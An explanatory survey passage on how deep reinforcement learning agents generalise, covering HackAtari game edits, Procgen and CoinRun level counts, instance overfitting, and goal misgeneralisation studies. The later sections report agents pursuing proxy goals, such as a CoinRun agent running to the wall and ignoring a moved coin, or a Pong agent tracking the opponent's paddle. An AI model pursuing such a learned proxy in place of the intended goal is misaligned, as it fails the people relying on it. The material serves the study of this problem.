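In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used these edits to test agents trained only on the original games. These included agents trained with PPO, the algorithm behind the main agent in KAGE-Bench, and with IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. The researchers also tested object-based agents, which work from extracted objects instead of the raw screen.

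To compare games with very different points systems, researchers often use a human-normalised score:

HNS = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Normalised scores set random play at 0 and the human reference at 1. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 games, but its average stayed above the human reference. Both can be true because Atari agents can start far above that reference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random play earns 0 points, the human reference earns 30 and an agent earns 300. The agent's normalised score is 10. If it earns 120 points in an altered version, it has lost 60% of its points, but its normalised score is still 4.

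The human reference also comes from experts playing the original games. If an alteration makes a game easier, experts would probably score higher too, so a result above 1 in an altered game doesn't show that the agent would beat a person at that version. The change in the agent's own score is more informative about transfer.

The object-based agents coped well with new colours but failed in many of the games with altered play. We can infer little about what they learned from their resistance to colour changes, because if the program that extracts the objects reports the same paddle at the same position whatever its colour, the policy's input stays the same. When play changes, the list of objects changes too, and the policy has to produce suitable actions for a list it may never have received. Similarly, A3C with its 34 extra channels had the objects and still failed to use them in new arrangements.

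### Why test an easier game?

Most earlier tests of robustness made games harder or left their difficulty uncontrolled. Delfosse and colleagues concentrated on simplifications because an agent's failure in a harder game may show only that the game is hard. People also do worse when a game gets harder. If the cars in Freeway stop moving, anyone who understands the game should find it easier to cross the road. An agent that now fails must have learned something other than how to cross a road safely. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts.

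This answers the difficulty that arose when the lever moved around a corner and the robot had to search for it. But the argument requires the altered game to be easier under the same scoring, and some of the edits do not meet that condition. The variations of Kangaroo and Seaquest remove enemies from which the agents had earned points. In Seaquest, the player scores by shooting sharks and enemy submarines, so even a flawless player may score less without them, and a lower score partly reflects the change in available reward.

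Delfosse and colleagues tested human players to check that the changes had made the games easier for people. People generally maintained or improved their scores in the altered versions, except in Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, while the agents' scores often collapsed. An agent's failure in those two games is weaker evidence, because the human results don't confirm that the altered version was easier.

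The study reports that 160 people completed the experiment and 128 remained after exclusions, but the text of its results gives 134, so it's unclear which sample produced the statistics. Six extra participants are unlikely to change the broad contrast between people and the agents.

The order of play is a bigger concern, because everyone played the original game first and some people may have improved just from warming up. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much practice alone adds. The sample information page for participants also names the change in advance, telling them, for instance, that the cars will stand still, while the agent has only what appears on the screen. People could keep learning during the altered game, but the agents' training was over. The human scores therefore show that people could handle the changes, but they do not measure zero-shot transfer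 as strictly as the agents' scores do.

### Parked cars are also an unfamiliar sight

Stopping all the cars in Freeway makes the game simpler, but it also gives an agent trained on the original version unfamiliar input. Atari agents usually receive several recent frames together so that they can detect motion, and in training those frames always showed the cars in different places. When the cars stop, every frame shows them in the same places, a combination that never appeared in training. People find the stopped version easy partly because they have seen many parked cars.

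Two similar changes to a road-crossing game can affect agents very differently. With the cars stopped, PPO scored about 7 and IMPALA scored 35. With the cars parked at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA scored 11. Each successful crossing earns one point, so the high scores show that the road was passable in both versions, and a person would presumably find both trivial.

These scores show that each agent could cross a road without moving traffic if the stationary cars were in the right place. But neither agent seems to have learned a general rule such as "go forward unless a car is about to hit you", because that rule would have worked in both versions. It seems more likely that each network responded to the unfamiliar picture in its own way, and that the response happened to help in one version and hurt in the other.

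Stopping the cars changes the transition function, so it is not a pure surface change. It can still satisfy Irpan and Song's requirement that one policy be optimal in every version, because an agent that sees several frames can tell whether the cars are moving. It is therefore fair to fault the learned policy for the failure, but the cause is uncertain. The agent may have used the traffic as a cue for when to move, which would be a shortcut in the usual sense, or its network may have produced arbitrary outputs for an input far from anything in its training.

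An experimenter could separate these explanations by slowing the cars gradually or stopping one lane at a time. A steady decline in score would suggest that the policy depends on the timing of the traffic. If the score collapsed suddenly, and only when every car had stopped, that would suggest the unfamiliar picture is the cause. Training a new agent on the stopped traffic would also show what score the algorithm can reach there.

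By late 2026, researchers routinely cited the HackAtari findings as evidence that game-playing agents are fragile. *JAXtari* (2026) cites them among the evidence that agents often fail completely after a trivial simplification or a visual change, and it rebuilds Atari-style games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules and objects directly. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari as a routine follow-up test, training agents on 13 original games with five random seeds each and evaluating them on modified versions. Such a test should probably include more than one version of each modification, because a single version of Freeway could have made either PPO or IMPALA look competent.

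### Variations that came with the cartridge

Atari's designers made variations of many games, which players selected with switches on the console. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used all 72 versions of three games, with 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. The designers wanted to challenge human players and knew nothing of neural networks, so their choices are less likely than a researcher's to favour a particular conclusion about transfer.

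Most of the changes make a game harder or alter its rules. In Space Invaders, the enemy's bombs can fall faster or zigzag, the shields can move, the invaders can be invisible, and the player's cannon can be wider and easier to hit. In Breakout, the paddle can be smaller, or the ball can break straight through the bricks. In Freeway, traffic can be heavier, cars can change speed, and a collision can send the chicken all the way back to the kerb.

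Rusu and colleagues used Rainbow-IQN, an improved form of the deep Q-network, to train separate agents on each version for 200 million steps. They then took the agents trained only on the basic game, tested them on each other version without further training, and expressed their scores as percentages of those achieved by the specialists, the agents trained on that version. The specialists provide a control that the test with parked cars lacked. If a specialist plays a version well, that version's images contain enough information and the algorithm can learn it.

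They found "a surprising amount of positive zero-shot transfer", especially in Breakout. The transferred agents usually did worse than the specialists, but they did better in Timed Breakout. According to Rusu and colleagues, that version has the same transition dynamics as the ordinary game and displays the time instead of the score. The specialists had done unexpectedly badly there with the same amount of training, so the percentage above 100 does not indicate exceptional transfer. The result still shows that the basic agents could ignore the different display.

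Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which changes mattered. This method divides the variation in scores into a part due to each kind of change, a part due to interactions between changes, and an unexplained part. Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. As an invented example, suppose fast bombs lower an agent's score by 100 points and invisible invaders lower it by 150. If the two together lower it by 400, the interaction accounts for the remaining 150.

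Interactions between changes were statistically significant in all three games, consistent with Stone and colleagues' finding that combined visual changes harm performance more than separate tests predict. The most significant single factors were cannon width in Space Invaders, the scoring and bouncing rules in Breakout, and traffic density in Freeway. Zigzagging bombs had no significant effect on their own after correction for multiple comparisons. Widening the cannon changes how it looks but also makes the player easier to hit, so its effect cannot be attributed to appearance alone.

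These results probably show the agents at their best, since Rusu and colleagues reported the top three from a search over training settings. The researchers also trained agents from the basic game for 10 million steps in the new version, a twentieth of a specialist's training. These agents usually did better than they had without the practice. They also usually beat agents that had learned from scratch for the same number of steps, so the earlier training had helped.

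The contrast with HackAtari comes partly from how the studies describe their results. An agent that keeps 40% of its score has lost more than half of it, but it may still play far better than an untrained agent, which counts as positive transfer. Rusu and colleagues compared each score with what an agent could learn in the new version, whereas Delfosse and colleagues emphasised how much the agent lost relative to the original and what people could do. The studies also changed the games in different ways. Their results don't support the claim that nothing transfers from a single game, nor do they show an agent that reliably transfers all of its skill.

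### People depend on appearances too

In HackAtari's Freeway, a parked car still looks like a car. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) removed such familiar visual cues. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, then redrew it in several ways without changing its structure, reward or shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

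Human players needed 1.8 minutes on average with the original pictures and 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the objects. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of the 120 players did so with the blocks. People had used the pictures to work out what to do. They did worse with misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of enemies and spikes, than with plain blocks.

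| What the redrawing did | Human time, minutes | Human deaths | Learning agent, in a smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 1.8 | 3.3 | Baseline |
| Turned objects into plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | No significant change |
| Gave objects misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | Not tested |
| Filled empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | No significant change |
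| Did the same and gave every platform and ladder its own look | 7.6 | 14.8 | Nearly twice as many actions |
| Hid the objects among many similar blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | No significant change |
| Hid all of these cues together | About 20 | About 40 | Not tested |

The version that hid everything was so frustrating that many people quit, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment to keep participants. Several players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Their paths through it looked almost random, although left and right still worked normally and objects still fell down.

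Redrawing the game had little effect on the learning agent. The agent slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network. Such a network applies the same visual filters across the whole image, which gives it a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. The agent needed a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for exploring, to solve even the smaller game. The averages include only successful training runs, so they would not show whether a redrawing caused more runs to fail.

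Dubey and colleagues trained the agent from scratch on each version, so they measured how quickly it could learn a game with those pictures. They did not train it on one version and test it on another, as KAGE-Bench and HackAtari do, so their results don't show that learning agents resist changes of appearance better than people do. The agent started with no expectations about keys and spikes, so it had none to lose when the pictures changed. In one of their simpler games, that lack of expectations also slowed its learning, and it needed about 4 million actions where people needed about 3,000.

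For people, though, the experiment was a kind of transfer test. They had years of experience in which fire burns, ladders go up and keys open doors, and the redrawn games broke the link between those appearances and the rules. The human advantage in HackAtari may therefore come from familiar pictures as well as a better grasp of the game. To test this, researchers could let people learn a version of Freeway made of meaningless blocks, then stop the moving blocks without warning and see whether people still walk straight across.

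Familiar pictures can also mislead people. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went directly to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

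## Does training on many versions of a game make agents learn its rules?

The Atari agents that failed when the cars were parked had trained on a single version of their game, so nothing in training penalised habits that worked only in that version. The natural remedy is to train on many versions. Researchers have found that agents trained on enough levels can play new levels about as well as familiar ones, but this has often taken thousands of levels, and the new levels still share everything that the game's designers left fixed.

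### How a seed becomes a level

Researchers get thousands of levels through procedural generation, in which a program builds each level by following rules. The program derives all its random choices, such as where to put a pit or which background to show, from a number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same level. According to *DiscoGen* (2026), procedural generation lets agents generalise over a whole distribution of levels rather than just fit the ones they have seen.

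Training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test levels are new to the agent but of the same kind as the training levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains agents on levels 0 to 199 and then tests them on an unlimited sequence of levels from 200 onwards.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent needs to train on. The player starts at the far left of a platform level and must reach a coin at the far right, past pits, saws and moving enemies. The coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. For each seed, the level generator picks one of three difficulties, then the number, length and height of the sections and the frequency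 of obstacles.

The agents trained with PPO for 256 million steps, each on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. Some used a three-layer network from early Atari research (Nature-CNN), and others used a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN). The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
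|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 CoinRun levels, agents completed almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring this gap below two percentage points. Even completing two thirds of new levels is a modest result, because an agent can reach many of the coins without seeing the screen. In a slightly different later version of CoinRun, an agent trained with the screen masked still earned half of the maximum reward.

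The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the agent sees only the cells around it and has to remember where it has been. A gap of more than five points remained after training on 32,000 mazes and disappeared only at 128,000.

### Procgen

CoinRun was the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The others include mazes, shooters and a game about digging for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels overfitted to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels.

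In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels, even though a larger set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. The same pattern had appeared earlier in a variant of CoinRun with several coins. The training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels, while the score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9.

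Another Procgen experiment was closer to ordinary Atari training. The agent played the levels in a fixed order and returned to the first whenever it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but performance collapsed in most games when the order was shuffled at test time. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. The rules and the level generator were the same in training and testing, so a change of rules cannot explain the failure, though it might in some of the altered Atari games.

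### Why a memorised habit stops paying

The agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels encountered about two million levels during training. Over the same number of episodes, an agent would have played each level about 20,000 times if it had 100 levels, or about 125 times if it had 16,000.

An agent can keep a habit such as "jump when the purple wall appears behind a crate" through 20,000 repetitions if only one training level has such a wall and a pit follows it. Among 16,000 levels, many will have the wall and the crate but no pit, or a saw where the jump would land. The habit then loses more reward than it gains, so training favours a response to the pit itself. Memorisation is still possible, though. In the maze game, agents solved 99% of their 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones.

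In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied how agents come to rely on irrelevant parts of the image. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network, highlighted the timer and the clouds. Neither affects the character, but both change with its progress, since the timer advances and the background moves backwards as the character runs. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000.

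Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with the three-layer network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small, which suggests the scoreboard was only part of the problem.

Song and colleagues describe the situation with a simple model. If s is the latent state and θ identifies the level, the agent observes

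φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f produces the part of the picture that works the same way in every level, such as the character and the enemies, g_θ produces the part that differs between levels, such as the scenery, and h combines the two. Because g_θ also depends on the state s, an agent that plays only one level can read the state from either part. In the simplest version, a linear controller can get exactly the same training score whatever share of its information comes from g_θ rather than f. In a new level g_θ changes, so the information the controller takes from it leads to wrong actions. Adding irrelevant inputs widened the gap between training and test scores, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number.

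### When the level itself is the clue

Even with the scenery hidden, an agent could still recognise some levels. A level may be the only one in the training set with two enemies before the first platform, and the agent needs to see enemies to play. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when an agent can recognise a level in this way.

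Bertran and colleagues define an instance as a level in which every chance event has been settled in advance, so the same sequence of actions always has the same result. In the full game, an agent about to jump towards the edge of the screen has to allow for a hazard where it lands. In a set of 500 training levels, it may recognise the level from what it has already passed and know that the landing is safe. The agent can then use its history to predict events that the game's rules leave to chance. They compare this to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart races through it without caution.

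A policy that uses only knowledge that carries over to new levels can provably score lower on the training levels than a policy that recognises them. Maximising training reward can therefore lead an agent to overfit.

Their example of a gambling machine makes the difference easy to calculate. If the machine has ten levers, one of which pays 60% of the time and the others 30%, the best general policy is to pull the good lever every time, for an average of 0.6 per pull. But if the machine replays one fixed recording of which levers pay on each turn, at least one lever pays on about 98% of turns (1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁹). An agent that memorises a paying lever for each of those turns earns about 0.98 per pull. On a fresh recording, the same list of levers earns only about 0.36 per pull, because most of the levers on it pay just 30% of the time.

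More instances help because one memorised list has to serve them all. For n training instances, Bertran and colleagues derive a bound of the form

expected gap ≤ √(2C² × MI / n),

where C is the range of possible returns and MI, the mutual information, measures how much the learned policy reveals about which instances it trained on. Quadrupling n halves the bound if MI stays the same. The formula also shows another way to shrink the gap, which is to make the policy depend less on the particular levels. It does not predict how many levels a given game needs, since MI is hard to measure and the true gap may be far below the bound.

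In CoinRun, an agent trained on 500 levels scored higher on those levels than one trained on an unlimited supply (9.74 against 9.14 out of 10), but lower on new levels (7.47 against 9.05), as the theory predicts. On the 500 levels, the agent trained on the unlimited supply also took an average of 4.7 more steps to reach the coin, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. That fits a more cautious style of play, although the difference varied a lot from level to level.

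### What else narrows the gap?

Many methods are meant to help agents generalise from a limited set of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with several methods from image recognition: penalising large weights (L2 regularisation), switching off random units during training (dropout), rescaling the signals inside the network (batch normalisation) and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Each improved results on new levels. Combining three of them was only slightly better than the best one alone, perhaps because they address the same weakness.

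Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. The experimenters either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave it a bonus for varying its choices. Like the sticky actions in Atari, this randomness disrupts memorised routes, which may explain the benefit. But these agents also trained for twice as many steps as those with L2 regularisation.

The gains from these techniques depend on which others the agent already uses. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, where every agent used batch normalisation, adding L2 regularisation barely changed the score on new levels, from 7.47 to 7.49. Adding the coloured rectangles as well raised it to 7.99. Their own method reached 8.23. It divides the levels into ten groups, trains a separate policy for each group on top of a shared network, and chooses actions using the average of the ten policies, so a behaviour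 that works in only one group tends to be averaged out.

Better networks help too, but only with enough training levels. After training on 100 levels, the two CoinRun networks did equally well on new ones. The deeper network led by ten points after 500 levels and by 17 after 4,000. Its structure probably matters more than its size, since it has 622,000 parameters and the other has 600,000, by Song and colleagues' count. On Procgen, widening the deeper network to about 16 times as many parameters also improved scores on new levels.

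In tests by Song and colleagues, networks with more capacity did not memorise more, and the networks that generalised best were the worst at memorising. The tests showed agents only the irrelevant part of the observation, so they could succeed only by memorising. In one simple control task, a three-layer network could memorise 30 levels, a deeper one could memorise two, and a still deeper one could not memorise even two.

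Another approach is to start training from more places within each level. If levels differ only in their starting state, as *Explore-Go* (2024) assumes for several Procgen games, starting somewhere else in a familiar level is much like adding a new level. Weltevrede and Horsch (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, found that training even on states with no bearing on the current level can improve results on new ones. The extra states can also make the agent's estimates of future reward less accurate, which reduces the benefit. Generalisation improved further when they increased both the range of states and the accuracy of the estimates.

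An agent can also learn to ignore most of the picture. Usually a network examines the whole image and decides which parts to hide, but that network may fail on an unfamiliar image. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that looks at each pair of image regions alone to decide whether one may influence the other, and pushes the agent to use only about 5% of the possible connections. With 200 training levels per game and ten random seeds, these agents did significantly better on new Procgen levels than agents using standard PPO or ordinary masking. The improvement was large in Dodgeball, where a good move depends on a few nearby things. The method suits mazes less well, since the right turn can depend on almost the whole picture.

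*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) instead changes how much the expert demonstrating the game can see. Its agents imitate demonstrations from 200 levels of Maze and of Heist, a game of finding keys to reach a locked gem. Agents did better on new levels when they imitated experts with a restricted view than when they imitated fully informed experts. The speed-running account suggests this is because an expert who can't see the whole maze has to demonstrate how to search it, not just which route to take.

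### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Agents given standard training also still struggle in Maze and Heist. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of Heist. After 25 million steps, they scored 6.94 on the training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels they scored 3.00, against 3.15 for random play, showing no measurable transfer. More training had improved their play only on familiar levels. Agents did much better in some other games. In StarPilot, a shooter, an earlier set of agents scored 18.4 on new levels, against 1.7 for random play.

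In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) studied a harder problem, in which agents never played the real game during training. The agents practised inside a world model, a network trained on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each game to predict the next image from the agent's actions. The method chose starting points and episode lengths from which the agent still seemed able to learn. Güzel and colleagues report improvements of 17% to 48% over the best rival methods that learn from recordings. The table compares the agents' scores on new levels with those that, according to Cobbe and colleagues, agents can earn with the screen masked.

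| Game | Best rival | Trained in a world model | Screen masked, easy setting | Maximum, easy setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 6.20 | 5 | 10 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 5.15 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 5.78 | 3 | 10 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 5.41 | 5 | 10 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.87 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.91 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 5.61 | 1.5 | 13 |

The gains in Jumper and Miner look substantial. In Maze and CaveFlyer, the new agents barely beat an agent that cannot see the game, and in Heist they score below one, so a 38% improvement there is not evidence that they learned to play. This comparison assumes the easy setting, which is usually used with 200 training levels. On the hard setting, an agent that cannot see scores lower in most of these games.

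### Learning from a single version

A designer who knows how a change affects the game may not need many versions. Chapman and colleagues developed a method that uses such knowledge. Their agent trains under one setting, such as a particular strength of gravity, but also receives the derivatives of the next state and the reward with respect to that setting. If s′ is the next state that the agent actually reached, the next state under a setting that differs by Δc is approximately

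s′ + (∂T/∂c) Δc.

The method corrects the reward in a similar way and trains the agent as if it had experienced the new setting. The error in the resulting value estimates grows at most with the square of the change, Δc.

In simulations of a pendulum, a running cheetah and a walking ant, these agents mostly did about as well as agents that had actually trained under neighbouring settings. But when the cheetah had to run much faster than in training, an agent with neither kind of help did best.

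This works for quantities that change smoothly, such as mass or friction. It would not help in CoinRun, because a seed is just a label for a level. Level 42 need not resemble level 41, and there is no derivative with respect to the seed.

### What more levels cannot teach

The best evidence for training on many versions is still the bottom row of the CoinRun table. Those agents completed 98% of levels they had never seen, so they must have learned something that works across the generator's layouts, such as when to jump and how to avoid a moving enemy. Bertran and colleagues' theory supports this, since the dynamics of a large enough set of instances match those of the game itself.

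The approach also works outside games. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a navigation policy trained on 3,600 hours of data from 153 locations. In new places, it almost matched a policy that had also trained on data from those places. The first policy learned from demonstrations rather than reward, but its result is a strong case for diversity, because real streets vary without anyone having to design the variation.

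A generator varies only the features its designers chose. Procgen's mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, so success on a new maze is weak evidence that an agent could solve one of 40 by 40. New levels from the same generator mostly test interpolation, meaning performance within the range that training covered. A level made by hand can fall outside that range. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports results on 12 hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents trained on randomly generated levels solved none of them. Agents trained with ACCEL, a method that adapts the choice of levels during training, solved 11 at least some of the time. The choice of training levels therefore matters as well as their number, although the agents trained on random levels may have failed to learn Sokoban at all.

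The rules also stay fixed in most of these games. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within one environment does not generally prepare an agent for environments with different rules, and that training has to vary the rules too.

Even with fixed rules, training on more levels can't teach an agent to distinguish two goals that always coincide. CoinRun's generator puts the coin at the far right of every level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" require much the same actions. An agent could play two million levels without learning which goal its designers meant, and an experimenter has to move the coin to find out which one it follows.

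## What did the agent learn when several rules fit its training?

In ordinary CoinRun, "run to the right-hand end" and "go to the coin" fit the training equally well. A perfect version of either policy collects 100 coins over 100 levels, so both earn the same reward.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. They prove that a training method with no preference among the agents that perform perfectly in such an environment can produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that the policy a real method produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the network. It also depends on the learner's inductive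 bias, its tendency to prefer some of the fitting rules to others.

### How much difference do a few odd levels make?

Suppose the designers put the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels. A run of 100 episodes then contains two such levels on average, although about 13% of such runs contain none. Let α be the share of levels with a moved coin, and let q be the probability that an agent running right picks up a moved coin by accident. If both policies otherwise always succeed, going to the coin has a success rate of 1, and running right has a success rate of

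1 − α(1 − q).

The incentive to learn about the coin is the difference, α(1 − q), which grows in proportion to the share of odd levels.

| Levels with a moved coin | Extra coins per 100 episodes from going to the coin, if running right never hits a moved coin | The same, if running right hits half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |

When the coin is moved in 2% of training levels, an agent that ignores it still collects 98 or 99 coins out of 100, and training might well stop there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can do badly there on the intended goal. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy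 that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing in the other levels. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible score, it can accept this one when α is no larger than ε. With ε = 0.03, running right is good enough when the coin is moved in 2% of levels, but not when it is moved in 10%.

A small incentive may still be enough in practice, because training is long. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, an agent that plays two million levels encounters about 40,000 of them.

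### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The researchers also trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. Random placement in 2% of the levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more.

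An agent that runs right hits some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins can hide the problem. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so they may not have ignored it completely. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how high the accidental score can be. Its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

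Every level ends in a tall wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just running right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

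In a maze game, the researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region near the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

Another game, Keys and Chests, rewards the agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

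### Loss of competence or another goal?

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays competent in the new situation but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one. An agent can also fail by losing its competence, which they illustrate in slides on the same work with a CoinRun agent that sees the game with altered contrast. Both kinds of failure lower the score, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to record what the agent does when it fails to collect the reward.

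Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one environment, where an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past obstacles, even though it could observe its reward becoming more and more negative. Standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at following the bot made its result worse.

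Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little extra tuning would make it succeed. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, whether or not the network represents a goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure whether an agent was pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated how likely a path would be if the agent were heading for some square, and how likely it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary policy. The resulting probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the evidence for a "run right" goal comes from watching the agent and from follow-up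 experiments such as the permeable wall.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A cue can mislead an agent even when the goal seems obvious. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) noticed that the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can position its own paddle by tracking either one.

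Some agents make decisions through a readable decision tree, which makes it possible to see what rule they learned. The tree uses quantities such as the distance between two objects. In Pong, it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This was a reasonable rule to learn, because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle may be easier to track.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and both the tree-based agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. A tree-based agent trained from the start without the opponent in its inputs could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent, so hiding the opponent did not remove information that every player needs.

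Another version freezes the opponent's paddle after it returns the ball. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO agents averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 in this version, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the frozen version scored 18.1, so the game was winnable and the picture contained enough information to win it. Human players averaged −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 with the frozen paddle, though the sample may have been as small as three people. Since the agents trained on the normal game scored about the same as people with the frozen paddle, the evidence that they had learned a shortcut is the 28.6-point drop from their normal score.

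A frozen paddle is also unfamiliar to the agents, like the parked cars in Freeway, which could account for some of the fall. The decision tree is separate evidence that the paddle was the cue, at least for the tree-based agents. For the deep networks, the researchers had only saliency maps, which highlighted the ball and both paddles and would have reassured most observers. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) conclude that altering the game is the only way to explicitly expose such a shortcut in a network whose reasoning nobody can read.

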